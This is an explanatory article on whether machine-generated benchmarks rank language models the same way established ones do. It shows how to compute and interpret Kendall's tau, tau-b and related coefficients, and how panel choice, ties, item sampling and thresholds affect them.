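# Whether synthetic benchmarks preserve model rankings, and how to read Kendall's tau with bootstrap intervals over items

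## What does it mean for a generated test suite to preserve a ranking?

A benchmark is a standard test for machine-learning models. Researchers give many models the same questions or tasks, score the answers and rank the models from best to worst. People used to write or collect nearly all the questions, but language models, programs and simulators increasingly produce them. Whoever builds such a test has to show that its results are meaningful, and a common way is to check that it ranks models in the same order as an established test.

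An *item* is a question or task with its scoring rule, and a *suite* is a set of items that evaluators use to score models. A *synthetic benchmark* is a suite whose items came from a language model, a program or a simulator. The *reference ranking* is the order of models that the synthetic benchmark is meant to reproduce, usually their order on an established suite. The *model panel* is the set of models that researchers rank on both suites. A synthetic benchmark preserves the reference ranking to the extent that it puts the panel in the same order. Researchers measure this with a rank correlation, often Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and -1 for reversed ones.

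### From items to a ranking

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models as test writers. It defines an item as a question, a reference answer and labels such as the format and intended difficulty. It scores responses by rule where possible. A multiple-choice answer must match the key, and a numerical answer must equal the correct number. Another language model judges the rest, scoring each response between 0 and 1 according to a written rubric. About 22% of the analysed responses needed this judge.

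Running every model in the panel on every item produces a table with one row per model and one column per item. The table below shows three invented models and five items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

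A model's score on the suite is the average of its row, and sorting the scores gives the ranking A, B, C. (Some suites average within each category first, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.) The ranking doesn't show that A leads B by a single item, or that B solved an item A missed. Tau, its interval and the related quantities all start from tables like this one, one for each suite.

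The reference ranking comes from a table of the same kind, and there is no special reason to treat it as the truth. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which is about choosing a few datasets out of many, uses the ranking on the full collection as its reference. Zheng and colleagues allow the reference to come from either the human-written questions their generators started from or a consensus over the generated suites. Agreement with that consensus shows only that the generated suites resemble one another.

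In an early version of this idea, *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, Jordon and colleagues (2018) measured agreement as the share of comparisons between algorithms that come out the same way on synthetic data as on real data. They pointed out that this share also depends on which algorithms are compared. If a panel includes several variants of one method, any error in ranking that method is repeated for every variant.

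### Three kinds of synthetic benchmark

In the most familiar kind of generated test suite, a language model writes the questions. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) split a document, such as a textbook, into its sections. A model lists topics in each section that would make hard questions, then writes one question per topic, with the correct answer and a justification. From a section on tides, it might write a question about why spring tides are higher than neap tides, with the alignment of the sun and moon as the answer.

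The answer key is the weak point, because the model that writes it can be wrong. Majurski and Matuszek ask for the justification to guard against this. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) has the model quote the passage that supports each answer, and discards questions whose quotations do not match the source closely enough. Human annotators judged about 85% of the remaining questions valid, meaning clear and answerable from the source.

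Other builders divide the work differently. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), a test of how well software sorts documents by library categories, first sets labels such as subject, genre and audience, then has a language model write a document to fit them. Because the labels vary independently, some documents are odd, such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly everything. Its software agents take a request in ordinary language, search for existing annotated data that suit it, and rework the data into a suite of 200 items.

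Templates are the second kind. A template is a question with blanks that a program fills. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) reproduces one from TemplateGSM, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Its blanks stand for a seller, a product, a place and some numbers, and one filled-in version is about how many air fryers Rosy Plascencia sold in April and May, starting with 238 in April. GPT-4 wrote TemplateGSM's 7,473 templates, which yield about 7.47 million problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead made templates from existing problems. They marked the names and numbers that could vary, set a range for each, and added conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as divisibility when the answer must be a whole number.

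When a test suite is generated from templates, its answer key is as reliable as the code. In *EngTrace* (2025), a suite of engineering problems, the program draws physical quantities, redraws them until the situation is physically possible, and then produces both the question and the worked answer from one calculation. However, templates make the wording somewhat monotonous. For example, a template in *CombEval* (2026), a suite of counting problems, produces the sentence "From aux_0, we select 3 elements without replacement to form aux_1."

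The third kind is simulated or rendered data. In face recognition, an item is a pair of pictures, and the model decides whether they show the same person. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, took twelve collections of artificial faces and drew from each 3,000 pairs that show one invented person and 3,000 that show two. Generators of this sort can keep an identity fixed across several images, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. But the items can still be poor, because two supposedly different people may look alike, or the pictures of one person may vary so little that hardly any model fails.

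### Why people build them

One reason is that good suites become less useful as models improve. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once used to test new methods, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Borsukiewicz and colleagues report the same problem with Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard test of face recognition, where most recent systems come close to 100%. When every model scores near the maximum, their ranking depends on the few remaining errors.

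Public test questions also leak into the internet text that developers use to train language models, which inflates scores. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data out of developers' reach, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Another remedy is to generate fresh items on demand. Bommarito can have new documents written after a model's training cutoff, which guarantees that the model has not seen them. He claims no more than that. Some search models favour machine-written text over equivalent human text, and using newer documents does not remove this bias.

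Generated tests also cost far less than expert-written ones. Shashidhar and colleagues imitated seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, for under $15 in computing costs. Majurski and Matuszek think it impractical to have people build a test for every professional domain.

In some domains the obstacle is access to the data rather than the price. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, mention healthcare and banking, where privacy rules can keep real records out of an evaluation. Face images fall under European data-protection law and an Illinois statute on biometric data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues observe that developers of face recognition can already train on artificial faces but still test on real ones, so the privacy problem remains in testing.

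### Equal scores, equal order, equal choice

A builder who says that a synthetic benchmark "agrees" with an established one may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that each model gets the same score on both suites. A weaker claim is that the models rank in the same order, and the weakest is that the same model ranks first. The invented scores below, in per cent, show how a suite can meet a weaker claim but fail a stronger one. P, Q, R and S are four synthetic suites that try to reproduce one reference.

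| Model | Reference | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 55 | 62 | 71 |
| B | 74 | 73 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| C | 73 | 74 | 38 | 50 | 58 |
| D | 60 | 61 | 20 | 31 | 64 |

Only Q keeps the whole order, although its scores are 25 to 40 points below the reference. P comes within a point of every reference score but still swaps B and C, whose reference scores are a point apart, so nearly equal scores don't guarantee the same order. S ranks the right model first but reverses the other three. Like P, R swaps only one pair, but they are the top two models, so a buyer who relied on R would choose B.

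Maheshwari and colleagues evaluate scores and rankings separately. They use the average squared difference between a model's results on real and synthetic data to compare scores, and a rank correlation to compare rankings. They argue that synthetic data with the wrong scores can still be useful, because someone choosing among methods needs to know which is better. Borsukiewicz and colleagues treat preserving the ranking as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark.

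There are decent reasons to ask a generated suite to preserve the order of models rather than their scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, remarks that a score means little on its own and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports that accuracies fail to carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings carry over surprisingly well. It would be odd to hold a generated suite to a standard that human-made ones miss. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) also shows that synthetic data can give the same comparison between models as real data even when the two have different distributions. For example, if the new items are harder for every model by about the same amount, all the scores fall but the order stays the same.

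Some decisions, though, require error rates as well as a ranking. Someone running a face-recognition gate has to keep false matches below a set limit, so they need to know the actual rate. A library deciding whether to let software catalogue its books needs to know how often the software will be wrong, and Bommarito warns that SHELF's scores do not predict this.

For someone who will use only one model, most of the ranking is irrelevant, and what matters is how much performance they lose by choosing the wrong one. *Synthics* (2026) uses artificial, physics-like datasets to pick settings for a learning algorithm. On average, its pick was the sixth best of 20 on real data. The paper also reports *regret*, the performance lost by using the pick instead of the true best. Many of the leading settings performed about equally well on the real data, so even the tenth best could have little regret.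 A benchmark that fails to identify the best model can therefore still be useful for choosing one, provided that the top models perform similarly.

### How far the choice of items moves a score

Any test suite is only a sample of the items it could have included. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 sets of 100 problems from the same 100 templates, varying the names and numbers but not the reasoning required. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's differed by around 15.

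Miller therefore treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions. The *standard error* of an average score is roughly how far we should expect it to be from the average over the whole pool. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many items. In Miller's worked example, which uses invented models, a score on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and a score on 164 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. A two-point lead on the shorter test could easily disappear with other questions. Two models are a *near tie* when the gap between their scores is small compared with the standard error of that gap, and their order in a ranking is then unreliable.

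Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. As the news site ExecutiveGov summarizes them, the first is performance on one fixed set of questions, and the second is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The draw of items is a main source of error for generalized accuracy but doesn't affect benchmark accuracy, because the set is fixed. A claim that a synthetic benchmark ranks models correctly is nearly always about the broader population, since few people care about the particular 200 questions a generator wrote.

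Nobody can test models on the whole pool, but we can imitate a fresh draw by *resampling* the items we already have. For example, drawing five items at random from the table of models A, B and C above, and putting each back before the next draw, might give items 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Item 3, which only B solved, now counts twice, and item 2 drops out. B now averages 0.8 and A 0.6, which reverses their order. Repeating such draws many times shows which parts of a ranking are stable and which depend on a few items.

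*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) applies a similar method to a suite of 899 items, drawing half of the items 1,000 times and re-ranking the top ten models after each draw. The leading model kept first place in 94% of the draws. Lower in the ranking, the suite could not reliably distinguish models whose scores differed by less than about two percentage points.

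## What does a given value of Kendall's tau say?

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at the models two at a time. Maurice Kendall, a British statistician, introduced it in 1938. A pair of models is *concordant* if both suites put the same model ahead, and *discordant* if the suites put the two in opposite orders. A panel of k models has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If P of them are concordant, Q are discordant and no models tie, then

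tau = (P − Q) / (k(k − 1)/2).

The table below gives invented scores, in per cent, for six models on an established suite and a synthetic one.

| Model | Reference score | Synthetic score | Rise | Reference rank | Synthetic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 91 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 88 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 77 | 89 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 84 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 62 | 85 | 23 | 5 | 4 |
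| F | 50 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 6 |

Six models make 15 pairs. The suites order two of these pairs differently (B and C, D and E) and the other 13 the same way. Tau is therefore (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73.

Every score rose by 9 to 23 points, but tau doesn't measure the rise itself. The two reversals happened because some models gained more than others. B led C by one point on the reference and D led E by eight, but tau counts each reversal as one discordant pair.

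### Reading tau as a share of pairs

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so P equals the total number of pairs minus Q. Putting that into the formula gives tau = 1 − 2Q/total, and rearranging it gives

share of discordant pairs = (1 − tau)/2.

In the example, the share of pairs that the two suites order differently is (1 − 0.73)/2, or about 13%, which is 2 pairs out of 15. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) explain tau in this way in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, where they test methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few of the questions. If we pick two models from the panel at random, this share is also the chance that the two suites disagree about which is better.

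A tau of 0.73 means the suites agree on 87% of pairs, though it is easily misread as 73% agreement. A tau of 0 means they agree on half of the pairs. Some researchers avoid this confusion by reporting the share of concordant pairs directly. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which examines whether small training runs rank training datasets as large runs do, calls this share *decision accuracy* and shows that it is tau on a different scale. A decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

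### Ties

Two models can get exactly the same score, especially on a short suite. They may be equally good, or the suite may have too few items to separate them. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so plain tau cannot reach 1 when there are ties. If both suites gave B and C equal scores and ordered every other pair the same way, plain tau would be 14/15, or 0.93, even though the two rankings are identical.

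A version called *tau-b* corrects for this. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, gives the formula in a study of how tau behaves in information retrieval, the field that tests search engines:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)).

T is the number of pairs that tie only in the first ranking, and U is the number that tie only in the second. Pairs that tie in both are not counted, so the two identical rankings above have a tau-b of 1. Without ties, tau-b equals tau.

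Suppose C had scored 88 on the synthetic suite, level with B. There would then be 13 concordant pairs, 1 discordant pair and 1 pair tied on the synthetic suite only. Tau-b would be 12/√(14 × 15), or 0.83, and plain tau would be 0.80. The rule that (1 − tau)/2 is the share of discordant pairs would no longer hold exactly, because the tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) uses tau-b to compare two cybersecurity suites, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, on the same ten models. In both suites, models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and name the attackers behind an incident. Tau-b was 0.29 for the first task and 0.24 for the second. If there were no ties, 0.29 would mean that 16 of the 45 pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on the two suites. According to the paper, the suites also differed in how they extracted answers from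 a model's output and scored them.

Tau-b corrects only for exact ties. A near tie still counts as a full difference in order.

### Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients

Many papers report Spearman's rho instead of tau. It uses the distance each model moves between the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (k(k² − 1)).

In the example, B, C, D and E each move one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Tau for the same two rankings is 0.73. Rho is usually larger than tau when rankings broadly agree, so a rho from one paper can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

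Because rho squares the distances, it penalizes one long move more than several short ones. Suppose A had dropped to third place on the synthetic suite, behind B and C, and nothing else had changed. There would again be two discordant pairs, and tau would still be 0.73. But the sum of d² would be 6, and rho would fall to 0.83.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company. It ranks 12 models on its benchmark and on real company changes, and finds a rho of 0.92 between the two rankings. Most models moved by at most one place, but one of Anthropic's Sonnet models dropped from second on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes scored within 0.2 of one another, so a small difference in score could move a model several places. Rho weighs such a drop heavily even when the scores are nearly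 equal.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. It's 0.94 in the example. Much of that comes from F, which is far below the rest on both suites. Without F, Pearson's coefficient falls to 0.86, rho to 0.80 and tau to 0.60.

Pearson's coefficient can also be low when the order is perfect. Suppose an easy synthetic suite gave the six models scores of 99, 98, 97, 96, 95 and 60. Tau and rho would both be 1, but Pearson's coefficient would be only 0.86, because the top five scores are squeezed together near the maximum. That is lower than Pearson's coefficient for the suite in the example, which put two pairs in the wrong order.

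In the idealized case where the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, the expected tau is (2/π) × arcsin(r). A Pearson correlation of 0.90 then corresponds to a tau of only about 0.71, and a tau of 0.90 to a Pearson correlation of nearly 0.99. A threshold that is strict for tau is much easier to meet with either of the other coefficients.

### Small panels and random order

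Tau can take only certain values. When one pair changes from concordant to discordant, P falls by one and Q rises by one, so P − Q falls by two. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a step of 4/(k(k − 1)). With six models the step is 0.13, and the highest possible values are 1, 0.87 and 0.73, so values of 0.73 and 0.87 differ by one discordant pair.

A small panel can also produce a high tau by luck. We can find out how likely this is by listing every possible order of the same models and counting how many agree with the reference order at least as well as the synthetic suite did. StatsRef's *rank correlation* does this for four objects. Of the 24 possible orders, one has a tau of 1 and three have a tau of 2/3. If four models are ordered at random, the probability of a perfect tau is 1/24, or about 4%, and the probability of a tau of 2/3 or better is 1/6.

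Six models have 720 possible orders. One has no discordant pairs, 5 have one and 14 have two, so 20 orders have a tau at least as high as the example's. A random order therefore has a 20/720, or 2.8%, chance of doing so. The table below gives the same calculation for other panels. Its fourth column shows the lowest tau that a random order reaches less than 5% of the time, and the last column shows the exact probability of reaching it.

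| Models | Pairs | Step in tau | Lowest tau below 5% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 3.6% |

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in the languages of the European Union, compares its ranking of five models with those of four other benchmarks. Tau was 0.60 against LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 against three expert-level or search-based tests. The paper calls these values descriptive rather than significant, which is reasonable because 14 of the 120 possible ways to order five models (about 12%) give a tau of 0.60 or more.

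For larger panels, researchers either shuffle the models at random many times or use an approximation. *RehearsalBench* shuffled one set of its 12 models' scores 10,000 times and got a probability of 0.0002 for its rho of 0.92. The approximation assumes that tau for k randomly ordered models is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2(2k + 5)/(9k(k − 1))). The standard deviation is about 0.25 for ten models, so the two cybersecurity results, 0.29 and 0.24, are only about one standard deviation above zero. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero. That figure fits Spearman's rho, but the standard error for tau would be about 0.19 because tau values lie closer to zero.

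Beating random order is a weak achievement, however, because a model that does well on one test usually does fairly well on others. Even a poor synthetic benchmark should therefore agree with the reference more often than a shuffled list would. In *RehearsalBench*, sorting the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, for a tau of about 0.33. Ferro cites a more striking case from search engines. Earlier researchers had marked retrieved documents as relevant at random, in effect using a random answer key, and the resulting rankings still reached correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. A small probability under random order shows that the two suites have something in common, but it may be only a rough separation of strong models from weak ones.

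### How the panel changes tau

Tau depends on the panel of models as well as the two suites, so adding or removing models can change it a great deal even if the items in both suites stay the same. The table below uses the suites from the example and adds four models that are much weaker than F and far enough apart from one another that both suites rank them in the same order.

| Panel | Pairs | Discordant pairs | Tau |
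|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A to E | 10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| A to F | 15 | 2 | 0.73 |
| A to F and four much weaker models | 45 | 2 | 0.91 |

Every row has the same two disagreements. The weak models add 30 pairs that almost any suite would get right, so the disagreements become a smaller share of all pairs. The probability of getting so few disagreements by chance also falls, from 2.8% to 1 in 67,200, because only 54 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten models have two or fewer discordant pairs. Yet the suite is no better at telling B from C.

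Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) raised this issue for search engines in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*. In a passage that Ferro quotes, they observe that tau tends to be higher when the ranked systems' scores cover a wider range.

Easy pairs can account for much of a fairly high tau. In an extreme case, nine models fall into three groups of three, with large gaps between the groups, and a suite always orders the groups correctly but orders the models within each group at random. Of the 36 pairs, 27 are between groups and always concordant. The other 9 are concordant half the time and add nothing to tau on average. The expected tau is therefore 27/36, or 0.75, slightly higher than in the six-model example, even though the suite gives no information about the within-group comparisons, which are the ones most buyers find difficult.

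Ferro tested how the panel of systems affects tau. He built 1,326 versions of a search system by combining 6 lists of words to ignore, 13 ways of breaking text into units and 17 formulas for ranking documents. He then compared the rankings that different scoring measures gave to random samples of these systems. With 100 systems and 50 queries, the average tau between two common measures, average precision and nDCG@20, was 0.81. When he dropped the weakest quarter of the systems, the average fell to 0.71.

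The number of systems affected tau much less than their spread did. Across all the pairs of measures Ferro studied, average tau was 0.746 with 10 systems and 0.756 with 100, because he drew both sets at random from the same population. A larger set makes tau more stable but not necessarily higher. Tau rises when the added systems are easier to separate than the existing ones.

An earlier critic argued that tau rises with the length of the list, using an example in which the top ten systems are in reverse order and all the others are in the right order. The reversed top ten contributes 45 discordant pairs however long the list is. With 43 models there are 903 pairs, and tau is already 0.90. Ferro replied that real disagreements occur throughout a ranking. The example still shows that a long tail of weak models can keep tau high when the top models are in the wrong order. This is why some measures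 give more weight to the top ranks.

A wide panel can be a reasonable choice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* repeats advice from Perlitz and colleagues, who study agreement between benchmarks, to use at least ten models at a range of performance levels. Its own fifteen models include some that are similar in ability and some that are far apart, so that a method has to handle both small and large differences. But a reader can't tell from tau alone whether small or large differences produced it.

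### Where the 0.9 rule comes from

Researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent if their tau is 0.9 or more. The rule comes from Ellen Voorhees's work at NIST on the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-engine evaluations. In TREC, human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each query, and the organizers score search systems against those decisions. Assessors often disagree about relevance, so the ranking of systems could have depended on who did the judging.

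*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) ranked the same systems using different assessors' judgments and computed tau between the rankings. A TREC presentation, *Consistency*, gives the mean as 0.938, so changing the judgments reversed about 3% of system pairs on average. Results were similar with other queries, scoring measures and types of assessor. A second presentation, *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, gives a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings of question-answering systems based on different single judges' decisions, and 0.956 between those rankings and one based on agreed decisions.

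A threshold of 0.9 is sensible because it allows 5% of pairs to be discordant, a little more than a change of assessor typically produced. Ferro reports that Voorhees also treated values below 0.8 as a sign of noticeable changes, and that other researchers adopted both numbers as standard thresholds.

These thresholds come from TREC experiments that ranked dozens of systems and changed only the relevance judgments, keeping the queries and documents the same. They don't automatically carry over to a synthetic benchmark, which replaces the items and often ranks ten models or fewer. With six models, a single discordant pair lowers tau to 0.87, so only an identical order meets the 0.9 threshold. With ten models, the ranking can have up to two discordant pairs and still meet it.

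Sanderson and Soboroff concluded that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. In Ferro's results, for example, the average tau between average precision and R-precision was 0.93 with all systems included and 0.89 without the weakest quarter. By the 0.9 rule, the two measures are equivalent only when the weakest systems are included, although neither measure has changed. Average tau across all the pairs of measures also rose from 0.67 with 10 queries to 0.81 with 70, so a fixed threshold is harder to meet on a shorter test.

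Established language model benchmarks don't reliably reach a tau of 0.9 with each other either. *Benchmark^2* (2026) computed tau between pairs of mathematics benchmarks. It was 0.99 for OlympiadBench and OmniMath, and 0.88 for MATH-500 and a set of problems from American school competitions. AIME 2024, a harder competition, had values of about 0.62 to 0.71 with the others. A synthetic mathematics suite with a tau of 0.85 against one of these benchmarks would fail the 0.9 rule, even though it would agree with its reference more closely than AIME 2024 does with the others, provided that the panels of models are comparable.

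Comparing taus on one panel is safer than applying a fixed cutoff. When Ferro removed the weakest systems, nearly every tau fell, but the ranking of measure pairs by similarity hardly changed. If two synthetic suites have taus of 0.85 and 0.70 against the same reference on the same twenty models, the panel's spread has raised both taus, and the gap of 0.15 means that the second suite misorders about 14 more of the 190 model pairs.

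## How is a test of ranking preservation set up?

To test whether a synthetic benchmark preserves a ranking, researchers choose a reference benchmark, fix the panel of models, generate and filter the items, and score every model under the same conditions. They then rank the models on both benchmarks and compute tau. Their choices at these steps can change tau considerably, even when the generated items are equally good.

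Zheng and colleagues' study of language models as test writers illustrates the full design. It starts from four *seed benchmarks*, existing suites whose subject matter the generated ones imitate. CSBench covers computer science, WeMath mathematics, MedXpertQA medicine, and ToMBench theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and intend. CSBench and ToMBench come in English and Chinese. For medicine and mathematics, the researchers also varied whether the generators should write questions that refer to images. This gave nine variants. Six models each wrote a suite for every variant, and two more each wrote one for the English version of CSBench, for a total of 56 suites.

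### Choosing the reference

The seed benchmark is the natural reference for a suite that imitates it, since the two cover the same subject. If the rankings differ, though, the seed's ranking may be the inaccurate one, because some models may have trained on material much like its questions while others have not.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how much such preparation matters. They ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 established benchmarks, and the average tau between benchmarks was only 0.52. When they gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, average tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. They point out that the evidence for rankings carrying over well between datasets comes mainly from older tests such as ImageNet, a collection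 of labelled photographs.

A suite of fresh items might therefore rank models differently from its seed because the new items remove an advantage that some models had on the old ones. Tau would then fall even though the synthetic ranking was fairer. Training every model first requires a training set for each benchmark, so it is not a general remedy. It also measures what a model could do after adaptation, while most users want to know how the released version performs.

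Using a different established benchmark does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on which one the researcher picks. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 50 benchmarks with one another. (Its software package, BenchBench, is unrelated to Zheng and colleagues' work of the same name.) The second version of AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.57 with MT-Bench and 0.82 with Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), although researchers generally regard both references as measures of the same broad ability to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

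Two benchmarks on the same subject don't necessarily rank models similarly either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average Spearman's rho of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.68 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the difference between the medians may not mean much.

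Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all suitable benchmarks into an aggregate reference. A model's *win rate* on a benchmark is the share of the other models it beats. Its *mean win rate* is the average of these shares over the benchmarks, and the aggregate ranking sorts models by this average. For example, a model that beats 8 of 10 other models on one benchmark and 5 of 10 on another has a mean win rate of 0.65. A benchmark with widely spread scores therefore counts no more than one with tightly packed scores. *SimBA* (2025) also uses mean win rates, to check whether a few datasets can stand in for a large collection.

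Even when the reference is an aggregate, each benchmark in it needs to rank models reliably. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, excluded those with unreliable model rankings. The same check makes sense for any reference, because noise in the reference lowers tau just as noise in the synthetic suite does.

### A consensus of the generated suites

Zheng and colleagues also allow a consensus of all the generated suites for a variant as the reference. This requires no extra evaluation, because the models have already answered the questions. But each suite contributes to the ranking it is compared with, so the test is partly circular.

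If six suites produced independent random scores with the same spread, the Pearson correlation between one suite and the average of all six would still be 1/√6, or about 0.41, because that suite makes up a sixth of the average. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to an expected tau of about 0.27, so each suite would appear to agree somewhat with the average.

The inflation is smaller when the suites measure the same thing. If every pair of suites has a correlation of 0.80, a suite's expected tau is about 0.73 against the average of all six and 0.68 against the average of the other five.

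Leaving the tested suite out of the consensus removes this inflation. Zheng and colleagues already use leave-one-out averages to study whether models do better on their own family's items, and the same method would work here. But it can't remove errors that all the suites share. The generators for a variant all worked from one description of the subject, so if that description overweights a topic, the consensus will too.

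### Human preferences and real outcomes

A leaderboard of human votes doesn't depend on an answer key. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues study automatic ranking systems designed to match human preferences. But people want different things from a model. Many leaderboards fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single quality score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach can systematically misrepresent users who favour fundamentally different behaviour. A sound set of medical questions might rank models differently from the leaderboard simply because most voters ask about other things.

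A builder can also adjust a benchmark to fit a preference ranking. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts from an existing benchmark and an external preference ranking, and creates a new benchmark whose ranking fits the preferences better. This could make the benchmark more useful to someone choosing a chatbot. But a high tau on the models that guided the adjustment is weak evidence that the new benchmark preserves rankings, because the builder adjusted it to produce that result, so the builder has to test it on other models.

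Real outcomes are the best reference when they exist, since they are often what the benchmark should predict. *RehearsalBench*, for example, compares its ranking with results from actual company changes. Few benchmark builders have such results for a full panel of models.

For a suite that imitates one seed benchmark, a sensible compromise is to report tau against both the seed and an aggregate of other benchmarks on the subject. If agreement is low only with the seed, the seed's ranking may be unusual.

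### Fixing the panel

Zheng and colleagues had ten models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta answer the questions. On the English version of CSBench, they added one model each from Anthropic and xAI. Tau for that variant therefore comes from 66 pairs of models instead of 45 and isn't strictly comparable with the others. Several models also answered questions they had written themselves, although score gaps on questions from a model's own family were typically modest.

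Perlitz and colleagues found that agreement scores vary a great deal when they come from small sets of models. Tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared. Agreement was also lower for models next to each other in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh, than for random groups of the same size, especially when the groups were small.

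Benchmarks also agreed less when ranking only models of similar strength. Average tau was just under 0.5 for the weakest models, below 0.2 for the middle group and about 0.3 for the strongest. Benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

They advise choosing at least ten models at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods, and reporting agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. A wide spread of ability raises tau, so the figures for neighbours are the ones that show whether a suite can separate similar models.

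Models can be sampled evenly across the score range instead of at random. When Bowyer and colleagues choose the models for fitting their prediction methods, they divide the range of benchmark scores into ten equal bands and sample from each, so the methods are fitted on both weak and strong models. In a panel for computing tau, though, sampling this way could overrepresent very weak and very strong models and make agreement look better than it is for the models people usually compare.

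Whichever method researchers use, they should fix the panel of models before they compute tau. In a panel of ten, each model is in 9 of the 45 pairs. If nine pairs are discordant and six of them involve the same model, dropping that model raises tau from 0.60 to 0.83.

### Generating the items

For each variant, Zheng and colleagues condensed the seed benchmark into a *domain card*, a structured file that lists the benchmark's topics, typical terms, and requirements for language and images. The generator received material from the card and quotas for how many questions to write in each format and at each of five difficulty levels, and how many should be *adversarial*, targeting likely mistakes. It wrote in batches, and the software requested more questions wherever the suite fell short of a quota. Each suite had about 300 items.

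Quotas on question types make the rankings easier to interpret. Without them, one generator might produce mostly recall questions and another mostly multi-step problems, and their suites could rank models differently even if every question was sound.

The domain card also lets a builder generate questions without handing over the seed benchmark. However, the prompt template includes snippets of seed questions as examples, with an instruction to write original ones. A generator that stays close to those examples will partly reproduce the seed, which makes agreement with the seed easier to achieve, so a builder who uses the seed as the reference should check for near-copies.

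### Scoring under the same conditions

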